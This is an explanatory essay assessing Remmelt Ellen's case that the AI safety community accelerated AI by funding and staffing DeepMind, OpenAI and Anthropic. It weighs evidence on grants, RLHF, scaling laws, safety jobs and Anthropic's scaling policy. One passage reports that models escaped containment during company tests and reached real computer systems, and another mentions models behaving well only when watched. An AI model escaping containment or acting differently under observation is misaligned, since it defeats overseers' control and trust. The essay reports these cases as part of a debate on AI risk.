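# Remmelt Ellen's argument that the AI safety community has done more harm than good

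## Who Remmelt Ellen is and what he argues

Remmelt Ellen helps run AI Safety Camp, a programme that has introduced newcomers to research on the risks of AI since 2018. He is also a persistent critic of the field it serves. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, career advisers and forum writers who work to prevent disasters from advanced AI. Ellen argues that people in this network funded, staffed and vouched for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so sped up the technology that worried them. He calls the three companies "AGI labs", after artificial general intelligence, which is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

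He came to this view as an insider. On his page at Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, Ellen writes that he began organising for effective altruism in 2015 and "never imagined" becoming so critical of the community he was building. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see AI as one of the gravest dangers, which is why the movement overlaps so much with the AI safety community. Ellen co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands and then helped launch the first AI Safety Camp.

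He has since left the movement. In his forum profile, under the name Remmelt, he attributes this to "overreaches". He says that core people led technocratic projects with ruinous downside risks, that the philosophy favoured influencing consequences over helping people to choose collectively, and that the culture pushed both on others without listening enough. His posts suggest roughly when his views changed. Up to 2020 he wrote mostly about how effective altruists could coordinate better. In March 2021 he wrote about their blind spots, and in the second half of December 2022 he published more than a dozen posts, many of them on why people misjudge the risks of AGI and some on how to stop its development.

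By 2023 he was asking donors to pay for lawsuits against AI companies. He has also written *Artificial Bodies*, a 44-page book on the harms of AI, which he discussed with Hogan in the 2024 podcast episode *Safety, with Remmelt Ellen*. He now looks after the camp's projects that aim to stop or pause AI.

### AI Safety Camp, and a reason not to fund it

Participants in the camp spend about three months in a small team on one concrete project, under the research lead who proposed it. Ellen described the programme as part incubator and part talent funnel in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising page on Manifund. The tenth edition drew 405 applications for 32 projects. By the organisers' count, alumni had founded 10 organisations and taken 43 jobs in AI safety.

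The organisers do not all share Ellen's outlook. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), a funding appeal, a co-organiser explained that the two of them had split the camp into separate streams because they disagreed about the risk. The co-organiser wrote that Ellen thinks AGI alignment (roughly, getting AGI to act safely and as people intend) is impossible. Most of the camp's projects are still ordinary safety research. Around the start of 2025, Ellen estimated that there had been about five stop-or-pause projects in each of two years, and roughly five times as many projects of other kinds.

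That figure comes from a reply to Austin Chen, a donor who had given $1,000 and wondered why others were holding back. Ellen was unsure how well the camp had taught people to be wary of making things worse. He wrote that some alumni had gone to OpenAI and DeepMind, which "would be a reason not to donate to us". The organisers had already called positions at OpenAI "net negative" on the page itself, and said they were seriously concerned about positions at the other leading AI companies.

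The page lists only one job at OpenAI, one job and two internships at DeepMind, and one contract at Anthropic. These are too few to blame the camp for much acceleration. But Ellen judges his own programme by the standard he applies to everyone else's. He had done so before, in 2023, when he included the camp's research training in a list of the community's indirect support for the companies.

### The companies and their backers

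Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They met their first big investor through an event held by the Singularity Institute, an early group researching the dangers of AI. Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not trust DeepMind under Google's control. OpenAI later added a commercial arm, took billions of dollars from Microsoft, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and in 2021 started Anthropic, a competitor that was supposed to put safety first.

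Ellen sees a pattern that has repeated three times. Founders voice worries about safety, which helps them recruit concerned engineers and raise their first money. Then the company comes to depend on a technology giant for computing power, and its leaders stop needing the safety people. The disappointed ones transfer their trust to the next set of founders. He describes this as a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for when someone acts on your behalf but has interests of their own.

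His posts often mention two other organisations, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been among the largest funders of AI safety work, and it once made a grant to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do good through their careers, and its job board has listed jobs at the leading AI companies. Ellen was complaining to its staff about these listings by May 2023.

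### What he has claimed, and when

Most of the argument is in five posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Several of them also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety community debates.

In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (5 July 2023), Ellen listed early investments in DeepMind, the grant to OpenAI and several investments in Anthropic, all from people or institutions with ties to the community. He then asked what this funding had led to, regardless of the donors' intentions, and what would have happened without it, but he did not answer the second question. He also listed indirect support, such as career advice and conferences, but suggested starting with the verified grants because discussion of the rest soon gets vague.

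In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, posted on 7 February 2024, Ellen (2024) argued that a technical safety researcher who takes a job at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm "on expectation". This is a claim about the average result of that choice, so some individual researchers could still do good there. His four reasons include the complexity of the systems and the use of safety work as publicity, or safety-washing.

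Eight months later, in *OpenAI defected, but we can take honest actions* (2024), Ellen turned to what people should do. He wrote that OpenAI had recruited researchers as a nonprofit on the promise of safe AGI, then pushed the safety researchers out and turned itself into a for-profit business. The conversion was under way but not finished when he published the post on 21 October. Ellen thought safety researchers could no longer improve things from within, as they used to say they could, and that the rational step was to build pressure from outside through public criticism, lawsuits and complaints to regulators. He asked campaigners to avoid smears and to be open about which of OpenAI's activities they objected to.

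His essay on Anthropic's founders came out on 1 September 2025 and drew by far the largest audience of the five, with 131 points from reader votes on LessWrong and 79 on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ellen argued that Dario Amodei and his circle had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning, first scaling up OpenAI's GPT language models and then founding a company that competed on what its models could do. He also accused them of lobbying for weak rules, building ties with the US military, and campaigning about distant risks that were cheap for the company to address while playing down present ones that were costly. He concluded that helping them start Anthropic had been a mistake.

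Ellen said he wrote that essay to make a clear case against Anthropic's work, not to give a fair overall assessment, because Anthropic's staff already made good cases for it on the forums. He admitted that he skipped nuances and left out good things Anthropic people had done, which he said felt unfair. He still thought the conclusion was roughly right because scaling GPT and founding a competitor had each, on its own, sped things up so much that nothing else the group did could compensate. That is a strong claim, and if either effect was in fact modest, the omissions matter a great deal.

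The last of the five, *If 'bad guys' don't pause, do you?* (2 March 2026), is a puzzle. Ellen invites readers to imagine writing a policy for an AI company whose chief executive will approve anything that follows from eight premises. Some developers, the "bad guys", will go on scaling AI for profit or power even if it ends up killing everyone. Others, the "good guys", want to keep it safe. A company that pauses will not stop the bad guys, and once it falls behind, it loses its chance to make the most advanced AI safer. A company that stays ahead can distribute a safer version, but the bad guys learn from it and catch up sooner. If anyone ever builds a version that is unsafe enough, everyone dies.

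Ellen gives no solution, but he adds the condition that the company must also lobby for others to adopt its policy. This condition is probably meant to make the puzzle hard. "Keep scaling, because we are the careful ones" is a poor rule to promote to competitors who all believe the same of themselves. But a voluntary pause does no better under his premises, since the bad guys ignore it. A reader could reasonably conclude that only binding rules for everyone would help, or that the premises leave no good policy at all.

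### The argument in four premises

Put together, the posts amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The AI safety community gave the leading AI companies money, staff and legitimacy.
2. This support accelerated AI, in the sense that it brought a given level of capability forward in time.
3. The safety gained in return did not make up for the acceleration.
4. Withdrawing support from the companies and working to restrict AI would do better.

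The premise about support is the easiest to check, at least for money; there are no comparable records for legitimacy. Under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen complained that effective altruist organisations had been "singing praise for AGI lab leaders for years". He thought that honestly withdrawing that praise would make a whole community realise that it might have to restrict the companies' work. In the 2023 discussion of his lawsuit project, he argued that the community had leverage when the companies were start-ups, because they depended far more on its funding, recruits and ideas then, but that it had not used it.

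Acceleration is harder to assess because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another company would have built the same systems in the same year, the money and the researchers made very little difference. This step also assumes that faster is worse, which is a value judgement. Chen, the donor who got the candid reply about the camp, had said he might well favour "AGI sooner" if he had to choose a side. Ellen answered that even someone who expects researchers to solve alignment eventually should want to give them more time.

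Whether the safety gained was worth the speed-up depends heavily on another of Ellen's beliefs, that nobody could ever control AGI well enough for it to stay safe. If he is right, the comparison is nearly settled, because no amount of safety research at the companies could achieve its main purpose. Partly for this reason, he passed over the details of technical safety agendas in the 2025 essay. He also said that he saw no groundbreaking safety progress, at Anthropic or before it, that could justify the speed-up. Someone who thinks control is merely difficult still has to ask how much the research was worth and how much time was lost because of it.

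The premise about what to do next depends less on the other three than it seems to. Someone could think the early support was a blunder and still want careful people inside the companies now that they exist, or think it was a sensible bet and want to end it today. In his post on OpenAI, Ellen mostly takes the second line, arguing that the company broke its side of the bargain, so researchers no longer gain anything from the goodwill they had been protecting. Because this argument rests on changed circumstances, it would work even if the original bargain had been a good one.

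Ellen does not say in any of these posts that the AI safety community as a whole has been net-negative. The first three premises point to that conclusion, but it is a reconstruction. He comes closest to it in the lawsuit discussion, where he wrote that he was pointing out flaws in how the community "has acted in aggregate", and gave as his example its successive funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that the community's attempts to work with the companies and head off an arms race "did not work out", though not for lack of effort. Saying that an effort failed is much milder than saying that the world would be better off without it. His harsher judgements are narrower and concern safety jobs at three companies and the decision to back Anthropic's founders.

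The AI safety community also does research outside the companies, warns the public, lobbies governments, and trains people through programmes like the one Ellen still runs and asks strangers to fund. He evidently doesn't think all of this is harmful. To extend the argument in his posts to the whole community, one has to show that the harm from helping three companies outweighs everything else the community does.

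## Whether the community's money and researchers sped up AI

People with ties to the AI safety community put money into all three companies while they were young:

- DeepMind's first major investor was Peter Thiel, who also donated to the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a leading donor to AI safety work, later bought a stake of about 1%.
- Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
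- Tallinn led the first funding round at Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz also took part, and so did Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.
- FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, bought $500 million of Anthropic shares about a year later, without voting rights. Bankman-Fried was then one of effective altruism's largest donors, and police later arrested him for fraud.

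The order of events fits the cycle Ellen describes, in which disappointment with one company leads people to back the next, but the community's role varied. Open Philanthropy made its grant more than a year after Altman and Musk had set up OpenAI. Community donors funded Anthropic from its first round, before Amazon invested its $8 billion.

The community may have contributed more through its ideas. Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people who feared superintelligent AI inspired others to build it by telling everyone it was possible and immensely powerful. Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group worried about AI risk, and months later both helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor also recalled asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether their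 campaign might speed up the research they warned about. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh this harm.

### What the OpenAI grant bought

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested two years later. Ellen thinks the grant kept OpenAI afloat after Musk left and reassured sceptical safety researchers. He also points out that Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the grant for Open Philanthropy, was living with Dario and Daniela Amodei at the time.

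A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI quite likely the best it had ever made. The grant's purpose was to get a seat on OpenAI's board, which Karnofsky took, and the commenter thought this had made OpenAI pay more attention to alignment. The commenter also guessed that staff with effective-altruist motives had sped AI up by six months to three years, but attributed very little of this to the grant, reasoning that the money was trivial next to the labour and that most of these people would have worked at OpenAI anyway. So even a defender of the grant believed the community had sped AI up a great deal, but thought the influence was worth it.

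The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later asked Karnofsky about the grant in an interview. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a force for harm, and he thought it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. The board seat, which carried a vote on who ran the company, passed to Helen Toner. She joined the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023, which failed.

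### Whether Anthropic needed its first investors

In reply to Ellen's 2025 essay, Tallinn wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he thinks his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly. He admitted that the policy works badly if AGI comes very soon, because he could not easily sell his shares. Ellen largely conceded the point about funding and agreed that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

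He may have conceded this too quickly. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), a podcast episode with another early investor, 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down. It is unclear which funding round this was, and a start-up needs only a few firms to accept. Still, Tallinn's claim that Anthropic "certainly" would not have had a harder time without him and Moskovitz looks overconfident if nearly every firm it approached refused.

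Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time LessWrong writer, turned down an invitation to invest in the same first round, which valued Anthropic at $1 billion. He did not want to signal that another AI company was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. He suspected that the company had invited people from the community partly to get their implicit endorsement, since they would have had no voting rights. He also worried that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour.

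One commenter replied that a small investment changes nothing, so Dai could have invested and criticised the company in public. Another answered that most of Anthropic's early staff had joined because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that a large part of its value depended on this. Neither gave figures. Tallinn thought that having "aligned" investors had plausibly helped with early recruiting, but he was not sure. If the first investors sped Anthropic up, they probably did so more by attracting staff than by supplying money that nobody else would have provided.

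### How Anthropic's future founders scaled GPT

Ellen's case depends more on what researchers did than on who paid them. He takes most of the history from a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and others. People compare two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that the second model predicts people would prefer. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, so the method required little enough human work to be practical.

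Amodei wanted to use it on language models, but the existing ones were too weak to discuss human values usefully, so he and Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, trained larger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Hao reports that some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. In January 2020 he, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish published the scaling laws, which describe how a language model's performance improves as its size, training data and computing power grow. All four later co-founded Anthropic. Ellen asks why anyone who feared a race would publish the scaling laws.

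Anyone can check who wrote these papers, but the account of what people argued inside OpenAI depends on Hao's reporting. An Anthropic employee who joined the company in 2021 objected that many of the essay's factual claims are wrong and did not find Hao a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee said there was no time for a detailed reply, and did not identify any error in the history of GPT. The objection is too general to check, but it is a reason to be cautious about Hao's account of Anthropic. It is a weaker reason to be cautious about the account of work done at OpenAI before Anthropic existed.

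Ellen also concedes that his essay wrongly makes GPT look like the work of Amodei and other safety people alone. Sutskever officially directed the scaling, Radford co-led the work with Amodei, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported it. Even without Amodei's circle, OpenAI would still have had people who wanted to build GPT-3.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Amodei's team expected another company to scale up language models soon even if the team did not. Ellen thinks Hao's reporting refutes this. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, but its head of AI research could not persuade executives to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources but did not get them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for something so vague.

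This evidence is good but not decisive. Google announced its own very large language model, PaLM, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. But GPT-3 had already demonstrated the approach almost two years earlier. Google's researchers were clearly moving in the same direction, but later and with less money than they wanted.

The best general defence is Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and are not trying to speed it up, so one should expect them to account for a small part of its progress. He also argued that the more valuable a technique becomes, the more certain it is that somebody will develop it. Conjecture, an AI company that also worked on safety, disputed this in a reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that few people worked at the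 cutting edge, so obvious ideas could go unused for years. It added that AI progress is roughly exponential at first, so a small push early could bring catastrophe "significantly earlier".

That last step does not follow. If capability grows exponentially at a rate *g*, a one-off boost of a fraction *ε* brings every later level forward by the same amount of time, ln(1 + *ε*)/*g*. For example, if capability doubles every year, a 5% boost today brings any future milestone forward by about 26 days, whether it is two years off or twenty. For the speed-up to keep growing, early progress must also raise the growth rate, for instance by attracting investors.

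Ellen gives an example of this. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, who had been the one holdout against Microsoft's investment. Hao writes that the demonstration swayed Gates just enough for the deal to go through. Without the deal, Ellen argues, OpenAI might not have been able to afford GPT-3. This is a guess about what Microsoft would have done, but it describes a specific way a few researchers could have had a large effect.

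### Scaling first to make it safe

Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that his group could use the lead to make the model safe before reckless competitors caught up. The plan depended on OpenAI's leaders waiting, but they began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Amodei apparently felt that Altman had misled him.

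Ellen adds that the safety work itself achieved little. RLHF made models more polite and easier to sell, and he thinks any company would have done something similar once customers and regulators complained. Microsoft did so after the early version of its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, alarmed the public.

Christiano still defends the research. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and he believed researchers had to get the simple version working before they could make much progress on its deeper problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same basic methods. He also thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind. This is a serious answer to the charge that RLHF only made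 AI more polished, but it depends on methods of this type eventually being able to control much stronger systems, which Ellen thinks no method can do.

In the debate under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a commenter pressed Christiano on RLHF's commercial effect. The commenter argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other company had set it up except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot and that ordinary training on good example dialogues would have worked nearly as well. He also doubted that nobody else would have used RLHF. The commenter later pointed to Sydney, which behaved so badly that it was barely a viable product and seemed to have been trained without RLHF, though this account of its training was guesswork.

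Christiano conceded in the same exchange that the big argument for the work being harmful was that safety-motivated people helped train language models at all. This helps Ellen's case more than anything about RLHF does.

### The hardware overhang

Some people at OpenAI also argued that delay was dangerous. If AI research slowed while chips kept improving, an "overhang" of unused computing power would build up. Developers could later use all of it for AI at once, and capabilities would jump before anyone could adapt. Scaling early would use up the overhang, so AI would arrive sooner but improve more gradually afterwards. Altman made a similar argument in a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans.

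Ellen quotes Christiano as summing the argument up well. Christiano wrote that the effect seemed real and probably outweighed all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had been slower five years earlier. But Ellen leaves out the next part of the comment, where Christiano said he still thought the argument was wrong and probably in large part a result of motivated reasoning. He explained that acceleration had other, larger downsides, such as giving the safety community less time to grow. In his defence of RLHF he used a version of the argument again, guessing that overhangs cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding such research.

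Ellen's main objection is that using more chips makes companies produce more chips. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, Nvidia expanded production, and Altman later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in chip manufacturing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call Altman's excuse hollow for the same reason in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk. They add that the chips used to train a powerful model become available once training ends, and could then run huge numbers of copies of it. In that case, AI capabilities could jump suddenly even if no hardware had ever sat idle.

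The best reply came from a commenter on Ellen's essay, who thought gradual progress mattered more than late progress because it gives people longer to work with systems that are nearly AGI. Ellen asked how this accounted for the extra investment in chips. The commenter agreed that the boom in language models had advanced hardware, but thought the trade-off still held. Ellen said he did not know how to model it, and no one else in these exchanges did either. But the commenter's argument depends on chip supply growing about as much as it would have without the boom, and the commenter had already agreed that it did not.

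### How much sooner

Several people have put numbers on the acceleration.

| Who | What sped AI up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen | OpenAI's existence | At least a few years, to a product like ChatGPT |
| Defender of the OpenAI grant | Staff at OpenAI with effective-altruist motives | 6 months to 3 years |
| Commenter on Christiano's post | ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
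| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models | A few days |

All of these figures are guesses, as Ellen says of his own. Only the two ChatGPT figures come with any arithmetic. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and guessed that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. Christiano thought an increase of that size might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and allowed somewhat more for other effects. The commenter's estimate was higher because he or she assumed that this money went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and that a race between Google and Microsoft would make things worse.

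Ellen's "few years" is an estimate of how much sooner a product like ChatGPT appeared, while Christiano's estimate of weeks is for how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. A chatbot could arrive years early and bring AGI forward by only months, if AGI's timing depends mainly on chips or research elsewhere. Ellen's figure is also for the whole of OpenAI, which owed a great deal to people outside the community. The evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it does not show that the community was responsible for years of it.

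None of the estimates in the table covers what Anthropic has done since. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research, passing up a chance to start the chatbot boom. Ellen wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's later releases were not major advances beyond the state of the art, and that talk of language models as autonomous agents was "way overhyped". Both remarks were out of date by late 2026, when Anthropic was one of the companies at the frontier and AI agents could do long programming jobs largely on their own.

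The case that Anthropic competes on capabilities is therefore stronger than Ellen made it. The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that Anthropic sped up AI, because OpenAI was at the frontier too. If Anthropic vanished, the best available model would be about as good. Comparing the two companies' models can't show whether OpenAI would have moved as fast without such a close rival.

People also disagree about how bad it is to get AI sooner. Christiano guessed that a year of acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than 1%, though 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. Landau-Taylor blames the community for acceleration as harshly as Ellen does, but he does not think slowing AI down would help at all. He believes American institutions are getting worse, so a delay could leave AGI to a less competent government, and he expects a government persuaded of AI's importance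 would fund it for military use. A commenter under *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them. That seems right even if Landau-Taylor is correct about governments, because engineers and researchers could still learn from the accidents.

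## Whether safety staff inside AI companies do good

Ellen wrote *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* to argue against taking a safety job at Anthropic on the grounds that AI is coming anyway, so careful people should help to build it. Someone can reason this way even if they accept that the AI safety community sped AI up.

### Ellen's four reasons

Ellen starts with what he calls interactive complexity. He thinks safety researchers can never catch up, because they look for general ways to contain a model while other engineers keep making it more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world. He points out that engineers in other industries first narrow down what a machine is for and who will use it, whereas AI companies want a model that anyone can use for anything.

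Ellen has a good example from the summer of 2026. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models had escaped containment during the companies' own tests and got into real computer systems. This shows that the researchers are behind, but not that they can never catch up. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, which is the kind of work safety staff do.

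Ellen also argues that safety research helps sell products. Methods for inspecting and aligning a model make it more useful to customers, as RLHF did, and research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. This is true, but a company will fund whatever its customers want whether or not people worried about safety join. The case for joining is stronger for research that customers don't ask for, such as checking whether a model behaves well only when there are signs that people are watching.

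Ellen also argues that competition changes what staff work on. Managers can tell researchers to do work they never signed up for, and those who refuse can lose their jobs. He points to Google's merger of DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, to do research it could sell. He had also heard third-hand, but could not confirm, that managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on the Gemini model. By contrast, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work in late 2026, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). Ellen is still right that managers decide what staff work on, and they could move the same people back.

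Ellen's last reason is safety-washing. A company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. He mocked the "pretty visualisations" of what goes on inside a model, and OpenAI's plan to build AI that would align other AI.

Amodei (2026) agrees with Ellen that a reputation for safety attracts talent, though he is proud of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He says he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He and Ellen disagree about whether rivals respond mainly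 by copying the safety practice or by racing harder, and neither has measured it.

### The complaint to 80,000 Hours

In May 2023 Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours about the jobs it listed under AI safety. They included an IT support engineer to look after OpenAI's Macs and office network, and a software engineer to build OpenAI's products. The Anthropic jobs he objected to were a technical product manager and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian", who would work out the best ways for customers to use the model. 80,000 Hours described the listings on its job board as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, and did not warn applicants there about either company's record.

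80,000 Hours removed one software engineering job from its board, saying the job looked more focused on capabilities than the advert it had originally received. Nine months later, Ellen found similar jobs still listed and made his complaint public. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at the companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He referred Ellen to his own article on the subject, which also told readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

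Ellen answered that many people would click straight through to a job without seeing the article. He suggested linking to the article's advice on reducing the downsides just above the button that opened each advert. This request was sensible and easy to carry out, and the link would have helped even if Hilton was right about the jobs.

80,000 Hours later made a partial concession. In mid-2024, after a wave of departures and bad news at OpenAI, the head of its job board wrote that the board now listed only security and direct safety roles there, but still thought these were good jobs and did not see the board as endorsing the employers it listed. Another forum user asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise for an environmental manager at BP. The work might be useful in itself, but it would also help an oil company look responsible.

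The new rule for OpenAI suggests that Ellen was right about the less relevant jobs, at least at that company. But 80,000 Hours did not accept his larger claim that people should not take the safety jobs either.

### "If you don't take that job, someone less qualified will"

A commenter under Ellen's post made the usual argument for taking a job at an AI company. If a worried researcher refuses, the company will hire someone else who is probably less skilled and less concerned about safety, and the safety-washing will continue anyway. The commenter favoured taking even capabilities jobs, because people in an organisation tend to converge on shared beliefs, so a few persuasive colleagues who keep warning of disaster can change what everyone thinks.

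The argument that someone else would do the job anyway is sound within its limits, but it reduces the good a person can claim to do as well as the harm. Suppose a safety researcher would do work worth 10 units and the replacement would do work worth 8. Taking the job adds 2 units, not 10. Someone who takes a capabilities job because "anyone could do it" therefore has to justify it almost entirely by their influence on colleagues, which is the hardest part to check.

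Ellen responded by considering a different decision, in which 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending safety jobs at AI companies and explained why. He wrote that protests work better when many people turn up, and he expected a public withdrawal to rouse the community in the same way. He would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" join the companies.

The commenter's argument is useful to a researcher with a job offer, since refusing it would change one hire and might attract no attention. Ellen's is useful to a career adviser, who influences many hires and sends a public signal. Both could be right, because a particular researcher might do good by accepting a job that 80,000 Hours should not advertise.

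But a boycott would make the safety teams worse at companies that are still building the technology. It would be worthwhile only if the public signal led to real restrictions, and nobody has tested whether it would. A partial boycott might be worse than a full one or none, since the companies would lose some of their most careful staff but keep enough others to vouch for them.

### "Ceremonial" jobs and whistleblowing

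Another commenter asked Ellen whether he would prefer the companies to have nobody working on safety. He replied that he would welcome staff who narrowed down what the models were for, but did not expect the companies' leaders to allow it. If a safety job was "close to ceremonial" because its holder could not keep up with the scaling, he would rather the company left it unfilled and was open about its recklessness.

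The commenter doubted that these jobs were ceremonial, but thought even a ceremonial one could be worth taking. Safety staff can see what is going on. Engineers who have lunch every day with someone worried about the risks may take them more seriously. Internal politics can change, and an employee can blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, which an outsider can't.

Ellen called whistleblowing "the crux for me". If some employees exposed bad engineering practices, he would have some hope that safety researchers at the companies did more good than harm. If they never did, he did not see when their conversations with colleagues would turn into resistance. He wanted disclosures that could support lawsuits, such as which copyrighted works a company had used to train its models.

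The commenter who had made the replacement argument thought there was nothing to expose yet, because everyone already knew that the companies were trying to build AGI and current models could not threaten humanity. Ellen did not want to wait for models that could, because by then the companies would have too much money and political power for anyone to restrain them.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

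Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. A leading company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as showing how to test for dangers, sharing credible evidence of them and supporting regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the AI race.

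He might still take the job if he thought otherwise. He knows people who seem to do good safety work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful. Like the commenter who made the replacement argument, he judges the job separately from the employer.

Carlsmith concedes a good deal to critics like Ellen. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, and says he is "biting the bullet" by joining. He also raises the objection to his own project that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not stop those systems.

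Ellen had warned that long hours among similarly paid colleagues make it hard for people to keep their own judgment. Carlsmith took precautions against this. He needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there, and he plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. He also listed some of his disagreements with Anthropic, so that nobody would think he fully endorses the company by joining it. The list probably helps less, because many more people will hear that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined Anthropic than will read his long explanation of his disagreements.

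### What Anthropic has done

Carlsmith's argument depends on Anthropic doing the useful things he describes. Mikhail Samin argues that the company's leaders have repeatedly dropped safety promises and that its staff should stop trusting them. He reports that two early investors, Moskovitz and the FTX executive Nishad Singh, left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of what AI could do. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push that frontier forward. Some employees said the company had never explicitly committed to avoiding this. Samin relies on people's memories of conversations, so the investors may have misunderstood Amodei, though such a misunderstanding would have helped Anthropic raise money.

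#### The promise to pause

There is better evidence about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties stronger models to safety measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Safety staff might hope to win a promise like this, which would bind their employer when keeping it was expensive.

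Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new version requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and reports on the risks of its models. In April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Any company is always free to pause, so this addition does not replace the old commitment.

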